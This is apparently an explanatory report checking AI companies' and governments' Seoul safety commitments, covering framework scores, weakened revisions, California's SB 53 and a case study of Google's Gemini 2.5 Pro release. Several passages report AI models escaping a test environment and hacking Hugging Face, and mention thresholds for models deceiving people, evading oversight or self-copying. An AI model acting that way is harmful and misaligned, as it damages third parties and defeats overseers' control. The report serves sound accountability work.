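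Mistral may have a framework that the public cannot see. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. But it promised in Seoul to publish one.

### What the frameworks contain

A reader can check the contents of each framework by going through the Seoul text paragraph by paragraph and looking for the matching passage. Stelling and colleagues quote enough of the twelve frameworks to allow this check for the main promises, though that was not their aim.

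The companies promised to set danger thresholds that someone could assess. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is hard to measure but has a definite meaning. A model crosses it if, for several months, it allows improvements as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. Most of the other companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much is meaningful, so two honest engineers could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

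The companies also promised to explain how they would protect unreleased model weights. Amazon wrote nearly three pages on this and named its encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and Naver described no such measures. These are the clearest omissions in the documents, because neither company explained its protections.

OpenAI commits to halting further development at its highest danger level until it has adequate safeguards. Meta commits to stopping if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This excludes a model no more dangerous than a rival's. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, which is weaker than the promise it signed.

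G42 promises an external audit every year. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. Google DeepMind and Meta say only that they might involve outside experts. This probably satisfies the Seoul commitment, which asks companies to explain how outsiders take part "if at all".

A company can publish a framework that contains all of this without putting it into practice. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic and Meta had "substantially implemented" theirs by June 2026, while Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were still implementing theirs. For Anthropic, the institute relied on the company's own answer to a survey.

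### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They took these from an earlier paper, partly by the same researchers, that adapted risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking to frontier AI. The criteria form four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company looks for known and unknown risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
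- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it would know that a model was near the limit.
- Risk treatment covers its safeguards and how it tests them.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

Under the second group, the ideal framework pairs each measure of danger with a measure of the safeguard against it. If the danger reaches a certain level, the safeguard must meet a set standard. For example, once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack by itself, the framework might require that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its safeguards succeed. No company had published a figure like this for its safeguards against misuse.

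The researchers gave each framework one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% if it did not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". The researchers scored only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers, because they regard a framework as a lasting commitment and a model card as a record of what a company did once. They published a reason, quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

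One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. The study doesn't report how often they agreed. This method is less rigorous than the independent double scoring in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, because reviewers who start from an existing score may be inclined to accept it.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
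|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
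| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

No company reached 50% in any group. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

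G42, an Emirati company, came a surprising third, mainly because it did well on governance. It was the only company with a formal committee of managers responsible for AI risk. But SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. Advice from people who know the criteria would naturally raise a score, so this isn't evidence of favouritism, but a cautious reader might still leave G42 out of the ranking.

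The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A company can also earn marks for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything, while a company with careful engineers but a thin framework will score badly.

### Whether the standard is fair

Nuclear power and aviation developed their rules over decades and many accidents. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so it may seem unfair to mark a company down for not publishing that probability. On this view, Anthropic's 34% mostly reflects how young the field is.

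Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. They call their criteria "aspirational" and write that low scores may be natural at this stage. They chose the standard anyway because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same kind of assurance from AI companies as from other industries that could cause great harm. They also argue that AI companies can't rely on learning from accidents as airlines did, because some accidents might be irreversible.

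Their more convincing answer is in the last row of the table. For each criterion, they took the highest score that any of the twelve companies had achieved, then added these up with the usual weights. A company that copied the best passage on every subject from its peers would score 54%, without borrowing anything more from nuclear power or aviation. As a share of that 54%, Anthropic achieved 63%, the median company a third, and Cohere 15%.

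The objection is also stronger for some criteria than for others. In governance, the combined best practice scores 75% and the median company 20%. Risk committees and internal auditors are familiar in other industries, but most of the companies have not adopted them, or at least have not written them down. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice scores only 39%, and the methods needed may not exist yet.

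However, the 54% does not prove that one company could do all of it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). NVIDIA, for instance, scored highest on risk culture, partly for promising regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues concede that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

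### Why ratings disagree

The Future of Life Institute's index used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on its evidence, but not its scores. Seven outside experts received a file on each company with public documents, press reports and survey answers. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The institute set no fixed weights, so a reviewer who cared most about audits could base a grade mainly on them.

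| Company | SaferAI, late 2025 | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | No framework to score | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework to score | F |

The two ratings are more alike than they look. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, although a score of 34% would be a clear fail in most exams and a B- a respectable pass. The percentage is scored against a demanding ideal. The institute also gave its seven reviewers absolute standards, but each reviewer will interpret these differently when choosing a letter grade. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a C means that everyone agreed on a C or that some gave an A and others an F.

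Stelling and colleagues rated Meta above Google DeepMind, while SaferAI put Google DeepMind one point ahead. That one-point difference means little by itself, but AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only explicit commitments, and Meta had been more explicit about how disasters might happen and how it would monitor released models. The other ratings also count research and model cards, where Google does better.

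Some of the disagreement is due to timing. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, before the institute's reviewers began. The two groups also treat companies without a framework differently. SaferAI leaves them out, while the institute's reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for signing commitments and having a safety team. As a result, Z.ai is only one step below xAI, which did publish a framework. SaferAI's narrower method is more useful for checking the Seoul promise, while the index is a better guide to a company's general conduct.

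The index has critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the index's reviewers share the institute's concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable complaint about scores for safeguards in a finished product, but it does not explain why Mistral has no public framework. If anything, a framework matters more for such a company, because it cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

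### Comparing versions of a framework

Companies may revise their safety frameworks if they publicly explain why. A checker can find what changed by comparing dated copies of both versions with the comparison tool in an ordinary word processor. The important changes are often small, such as "will" becoming "may", a number disappearing, or a named committee becoming an "appropriate" one. A useful record includes the old wording, the new wording, the company's reason and the date of its model release nearest to the revision.

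Stelling and colleagues made this comparison for xAI and Google DeepMind, both of which changed their frameworks during the study. They also noted changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company and versions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside teams would test its safeguards | It may give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, the same | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" them |
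| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI research is dangerously fast at, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024 | It is dangerously fast if it accelerates substantially "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, the same | Three named councils oversee the framework | An "appropriate governance function" does |
| Google DeepMind, the same | No mention of competitors when accepting risk | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help to justify a release |
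| OpenAI, first version to a later one | A dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk | No such commitment |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3, February 2026 | It would pause by itself if its safeguards were inadequate | It no longer commits to pausing by itself |

xAI's most awkward change concerned its danger levels. The draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the company dropped from the final version in August. In July, between the two, it had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI may have had good technical reasons for dropping them, and a draft is not a final commitment. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company had learned something or wanted to avoid a conflict with its own rules.

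A revision can also strengthen parts of a framework while weakening others. The Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Meta's second framework adds a promise that can be checked, to publish a specification of how its models should behave. By June 2026, the institute had found no detailed specification for Meta's Muse Spark model.

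Anthropic's change is the most important, because the company was the first to publish a commitment of this kind. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic handled the revision better than xAI, since it published its reasoning at length. Stelling and colleagues link the change to an argument that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk.

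Conditions about competitors predate February 2026. The previous version of Anthropic's framework said the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Someone who compared only the headline promises would have missed this clause. OpenAI's framework has a similar one, and Meta's "uniquely enable" test also depends on what others have released.

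The companies defend such conditions by arguing that a developer who stops alone may lose ground to less careful rivals without making anybody safer. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, has made a related argument about thresholds that stay fixed while competitors carry on. This reasoning is sensible for a single company but creates a problem for the industry, because each company's standard then depends on the others', and one company's retreat gives the rest a reason to follow. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said they could support a pause only if several companies and countries began it together under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to go first.

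It is debatable whether Anthropic's revision is compatible with what it signed in Seoul. Anthropic gave public reasons for the change, but the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control makes no exception for what competitors do. It would be fair to ask Anthropic whether it still considers itself bound by that promise.

### How frameworks gained legal weight

Since 2025 several laws have made a company's own framework something that a regulator can hold it to.

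The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers whose models could pose systemic risks must show that they comply, either by signing and following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 or in another way. The code is stricter than the Seoul commitments in two respects. According to Zhang and colleagues, it requires a framework to define levels of risk by measurable capabilities and to include at least one level that no current model has reached.

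Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had declined, and Z.ai had taken no public position. The code is meant to apply until European technical standards replace it, in August 2027 or later. Its main drawback for outside checkers is that companies must submit their frameworks to the AI Office, but the public may see less of them.

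California's SB 53, a law in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026), so smaller Seoul signatories may not be covered. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

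The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

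OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence, only substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so there is no official finding either way. The case shows a weakness in the law, because a company that can defend itself by pointing to the vagueness of its own document has a reason to write vaguely. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Nolan that the law requires little, since companies basically have to follow a plan of their own choice and be honest about it.

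A company may also have more than one plan. In December 2025, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" that covers its duties under the Californian and European laws. It also kept its older policy, which it revised two months later. SaferAI scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. Before accusing Anthropic of breaking the law, a checker would have to establish which document contains the promise and whether the law covers it.

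SB 53 soon turned out to have gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an offline test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law did not cover the incident. It defines reportable incidents narrowly, mostly requiring death, injury or a catastrophe. A month after the hack, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law in 2025, asked for it to go further. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

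AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar ones passed in New York and Illinois. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These duties matter because a voluntary framework may not include them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

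**Consumer protection.** A company that breaks a published promise may also be deceiving its customers, and general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices could apply even where no AI law does. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under such a law over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was isolating its test environments better and spending more on monitoring. Eight other state attorneys general had sued the company in October, also under consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

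The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget reports that they also cover some marketing material, which suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Outside checkers make the same comparison, but the FTC can demand internal records.

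When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violation or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It is also unclear whether the agency regards a safety framework as a claim made to consumers. Few customers read one before they subscribe to a chatbot, so a company could argue that nobody relied on it. If the FTC or a court rejected that argument, a framework that a company published to keep a voluntary promise could be used as evidence against it.

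## Testing an alleged breach: Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 29 August 2025, about 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, of breaking the commitments Google had signed in Seoul. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, they objected to how the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, five months earlier. Google denied the accusation, but most of the evidence is public, so anyone can compare it with the text of the commitments.

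### The dated record

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), called it "experimental" but also the company's "most intelligent AI model". People could use it that day in AI Studio, Google's website for developers, or with a paid subscription to the Gemini app. Google opened it to all users of the app before the end of the month, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March*.

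PauseAI published a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The table below adds details from press reports and Google's documents.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google released the model with benchmark results but no model card |
| 2 April | 8 | Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
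| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said there was no card because the release was "experimental" |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reported that Google had not answered questions about testing by government institutes |
| 16 April | 22 | Google published a first model card, which did not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | 34 | Google expanded the card to 17 pages and mentioned outside testers without naming them |
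| June | About 90 | Google published a long technical report, again without names |
| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI UK released the letter, and TIME published the names of four testers |

According to TIME, Doshi said that Google first releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves it. The company then publishes a model card at the production launch, covering safety tests it has already done. But "limited" is an odd description of this release, because Google had already offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users.

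Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, asked whether the British or American government institute had tested the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute, but the company's statement did not address the question.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave results for content safety but none for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Google wrote that a report on those was "coming soon". The evaluators the card describes as "outside of the model development team" were Google staff, not external testers.

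Google reported in the expanded 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that the model had reached an "alert threshold" for helping with serious cyberattacks. The threshold is an early warning, set well below the level that Google considers dangerous. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. None of this was in the first card, so the delay kept a significant finding from the public.

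### The letter and Google's reply

Press reports gave the number of signatories as 60, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, perhaps because some signed late. Fourteen of them sat in the House of Commons, 22 (including two bishops) in the House of Lords, and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures.

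The signatories demanded that Google DeepMind define "deployment" to include any model the public can use and publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models. They also demanded that, for each release, it name the government agencies and other outside testers and say when they test the model.

Google had already told Fortune in April that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In August a spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute and other third-party testers, and "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". In the same statement to Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers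 accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*), the company defended its testing and reporting processes as transparent.

Google also named three other testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said it had shared the model with the British institute only after the release on 25 March. A reader of the main statement alone would probably have assumed that the institute tested the model before the release.

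### Testing before release

In paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it. Google says it did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there is no proof that it didn't. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests, because the first model card left out key results. He also suggested, as Kahn and Nolan reported, that Google might have finished the tests but was holding back the results until it released the model more widely.

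The two cards give the first suspicion some support. In April, Google wrote that a range of evaluations "were held prior to release", but it dropped "prior to release" from that sentence in the 9 May version. Google also wrote in the May version that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google may therefore have relied partly on the older model's results when it released the new one, or an editor may just have shortened the sentence. The dates of Google's internal tests would settle this, but they are not public.

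The evidence on outside testing is better. Besides what Google told TIME about the British institute, the company's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, describes outside groups testing "Preview 05-06", a later version than the one released in March. There is no public evidence that any outsider tested the model before 25 March. This does not clearly break paragraph I, which says companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The paragraph mentions a company's home government, but Google's is the American government, not the British one. PauseAI accused Google only of violating "the spirit" of this paragraph.

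Whether outsiders tested the model in time depends on the meaning of "deploying", which the commitments do not define. If Google deployed the model in March, they tested it too late. If Google deployed it only with the final version in June, they tested it beforehand, although Google concedes that they tested an earlier version. The lawmakers' reading is more natural, because people can misuse a public model whatever the company calls it.

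### Public reporting

The companies affirmed in Seoul that they would "publicly report" their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Google published benchmark results the day it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and a short account of limitations and uses three weeks later. Paragraph VII also required Google to be publicly transparent about how it was carrying out the other commitments.

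The evidence shows that Google reported after the release, but neither promise has a deadline, so whether this was a breach depends on when a reader thinks a report is due. It is reasonable to expect one when the public gets the model, since users need to know its limitations while they are using it. If any later date were acceptable, a company could keep the promise by publishing after everyone had moved on to the next model. Google could also have asked, when it signed, for a few extra weeks to report.

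Whether the release was "experimental" matters less here than either side implied, because the promise to report concerns frontier models in general and does not use the words "release" or "deployment". A better defence for Google would have been that the text sets no deadline.

Critics also cited the 2023 White House commitments, in which Google promised reports, including safety evaluations, on major public releases. They fit the accusation more closely but set no deadline for the reports. A checker should score these commitments separately.

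### Disclosure of outside testers

The accusation is strongest on paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain how outsiders, "such as governments", take part in assessing risks, if they do. Google did not mention outsiders in the first card, and in the expanded card it mentioned them but explained little about what they did.

By June, Google had explained a good deal about the outside testing. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the outside groups designed their own tests and had several weeks of access to the model, though not to its internal workings. They could turn off its safety filters, and Google paid them for their time. They looked at cyberattacks, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, at deception by the model, and at radicalisation and harm to democracy. Google wrote that the groups included civil society and commercial organisations, but did not say whether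 any government body had taken part.

Google could argue that it had therefore explained "how" outsiders were involved, and that the clause does not require it to name them. If a general explanation is enough, it could also cite its earlier report on Gemini 1.5, which described its outside testing programme. These arguments have some force for private testers such as Dreadnode, but they are much weaker for the British institute, because paragraph VIII expressly includes governments and a journalist had asked about the institute in April. Google did not disclose the institute's role until August, in reply to the press. So the lawmakers were right on this point when they signed the letter, though the disclosure to TIME then supplied much of the missing information.

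### Other companies and the choice of Google

Several of Google's competitors had disclosed as little or less at the time, according to TIME, Nolan and Kahn and Nolan.

| Company and product | Safety report |
|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | First card after 22 days, dangerous-capability results after 34 |
| OpenAI, Deep Research | After 22 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | None, because the company said it was "not a frontier model" |
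| Meta, Llama 4 | A card about as short as Google's first |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None by 29 August, after a release in July |

This is a fair objection to the choice of target, though it does not excuse Google, whose promise did not depend on what xAI did. If campaigners criticise a company that publishes late more than one that publishes nothing, companies may conclude that publishing less is safer.

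Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British lawmakers can reasonably expect it to pay attention to them. This is a good practical reason, but it doesn't show that Google was the worst offender, and a letter about one company can easily give that impression. A short comparison with the other companies would have prevented that.

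A comparison with another company can also count against the accused one. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one developer, including the British and American government institutes, along with what most of them examined. A company can evidently name its testers without revealing anything dangerous.

### What Google did next

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, which it released on 18 November 2025. It briefly put the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) online hours before the launch, according to a copy of the card. A launch-day article in The Stack linked to a separate safety report, so both documents were available in time.

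In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google explained that findings from outside testers had informed its decision on whether the model had reached a dangerous level. It also wrote that it runs its early warning tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. This is not quite the definition the lawmakers had asked for, but it would be hard to argue that it excludes an experimental model open to the public.

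The report again left out the testers' names. Three weeks later, in an announcement about closer work with the British institute, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing its models, including Gemini 3. This met part of the third demand, but the lawmakers had also wanted the dates of each test.

The letter may have contributed to these improvements, but the timing does not prove it. The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models had also come into force that August, and journalists had been asking about Google's model cards since the spring.

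Later practice is harder to judge. The newsletter thezvi complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google ran its dangerous-capability tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, but published only a quick summary. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives the month of publication but not the day. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists Gemini 4 Argon with the date 13 October 2026, but this is when Google last updated the card. Checking whether a card came out with the model requires a copy from launch day.

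Delays also matter more now. Google released four models in its smaller Flash series within 106 days in 2026 (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). At that rate, roughly one a month, a report that arrived 34 days late could describe a model Google had already replaced. In June 2025 Google had not put any Flash model through outside safety testing, so it would be useful to ask whether it does now.

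### A procedure for testing a breach

Both the letter and the press coverage contained avoidable mistakes. The mistakes did not change the main findings, but they gave Google something to dispute other than its own conduct. Six steps would have caught most of them.

1. **Fix the dates.** TIME and Nolan both dated the Seoul summit to February 2024. The UK government published the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit. For a model, the date that matters most is when people outside the company could first use it. Preview and final versions should have separate entries.

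2. **Quote the clause.** TIME wrote that companies had pledged to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments, but risk assessments are not in that clause. They come under paragraph VII, which has exceptions for security and commercial secrets. In the letter, the promise to "assess the risks" became one to conduct "safety tests", which is narrower.

3. **Ask the company before publishing.** The question should not leave room for an answer that is true but incomplete. Asked whether the British institute tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could simply say yes. "On what date did the institute first receive the model?" is a better question.

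4. **Record non-answers accurately.** A useful note gives the date, the exact question and whatever the company replied. The lawmakers wrote that Google "refused to confirm" whether government agencies had taken part, whereas Nolan and Kahn had reported only that its statement failed to address the question. Silence may be a refusal, but it may also mean that the press office did not know.

5. **Separate late from never.** In the letter, the lawmakers criticised the "minimal" card from April but did not mention the June report, which has more than two pages on outside testing. PauseAI did mention later reports in its background document. A fair accusation gives the date of each missing item and, if the company has since published it, the number of days it was late.

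6. **Compare with peers.** The same measure should apply to every company, such as days from public access to the first dangerous-capability results. By the simpler measure of days to a first safety report, Google and OpenAI's Deep Research tie at 22.

In this case, the steps support an accusation that is narrower than the letter's and that Google would find harder to call "inaccurate": the company published its dangerous-capability results 34 days after release and did not disclose the British institute's role for five months, despite being asked directly.

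## Checking what governments promised and did

If Google appears to break a promise, critics can question Google, but no single government is responsible for a promise that 27 made together. The ministers at Seoul planned to develop proposals on severe risks, but their statement didn't say which country would write them, so each of the 27 could later say it had been waiting for the others.

Governments also change, and new ministers may not feel bound by a predecessor's non-binding text, even though the state is still the signatory. The British government published the main Bletchley and Seoul texts under Rishi Sunak, who lost power in July 2024, and its website now labels them as his government's work. The United States changed presidents three weeks before the Paris summit.

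Finally, governments report on their own promises. In UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement from the week after Bletchley, a minister was "proud to share what the UK has achieved". Such statements are useful because they are dated official claims that outsiders can compare with the agreed text, though a host can't be expected to list what it failed to get.

### Testing models before release

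According to the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak announced a "historic agreement" at the end of the Bletchley summit, with governments and companies working together to test models before and after release. The statement that the UK government published the same day is weaker. In it, the governments and companies present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and agreed that external tests should take place before and after release. Governments also recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that this happens, but they did not claim a right to demand models, and no company undertook to hand one over.

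The statement limits each government's role to models "developed within their countries". Most of the participating companies were American, so most of this responsibility fell on the US government rather than the British hosts. The statement still allows other governments to protect their citizens from models released in their countries.

Britain made the firmest promise, that its new AI Safety Institute would build an evaluation process in time to assess the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

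Since then, access has varied by company. By May 2024, according to press reports, three of four major developers had not provided the access they had agreed to. In 2025, Google gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, while another developer listed both the British and American institutes among its outside testers. The fairest score at the end of 2025 would therefore be "partly kept".

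A more useful record would list, for each model, the date a government institute first received it and the date the public did.

### Thresholds for severe risk

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) set a deadline for the promise on thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The dangerous abilities they named were helping people outside government make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

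The UK government announced that the nations had "signed up to developing proposals", but the ministers had expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This did not require them to agree on any thresholds or to publish the proposals. One discussion paper circulated by 9 February 2025 would have fulfilled that ambition.

The Paris texts show no sign of even that. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025 and reported that it contained neither thresholds nor any plan to develop them later. The version that the Council of the EU sent to delegations on 7 February also lacks thresholds. The governments could still have exchanged proposals in private, and any of them could show that it had done so by producing a dated document.

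France had endorsed the ministers' statement in May 2024. By the time of the leak eight months later, Anne Bouverot, who was in charge of the Paris summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. It seems very unlikely that her team would press other countries for thresholds.

India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the hosts of the later summits, also endorsed the plan. The declaration from India's summit contained no concrete commitments, Swissinfo reported, so the promise was still unfulfilled in the summits' texts as of February 2026. Under the EU's code of practice, each company defines its own levels of risk, so the code does not replace the thresholds that the ministers wanted to identify together.

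### The network of institutes

Governments did better with their plan to connect the AI safety institutes. Ten countries and the EU endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which backed international cooperation on testing. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched a network in San Francisco. The founders included Kenya, which had not endorsed the statement, but not Germany or Italy, which had. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its purpose as "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

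The British institute and the international network both dropped "safety" from their names. The institute became the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit, according to CSIS. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* briefly explained the network's new name as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

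It is less clear how much the network's work changed. At the Seoul summit, ministers had planned to share evaluation datasets and establish guidelines for safety testing, and both plans fit the new name well. The network has since met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. This is reasonable evidence that the members are still doing part of what they promised.

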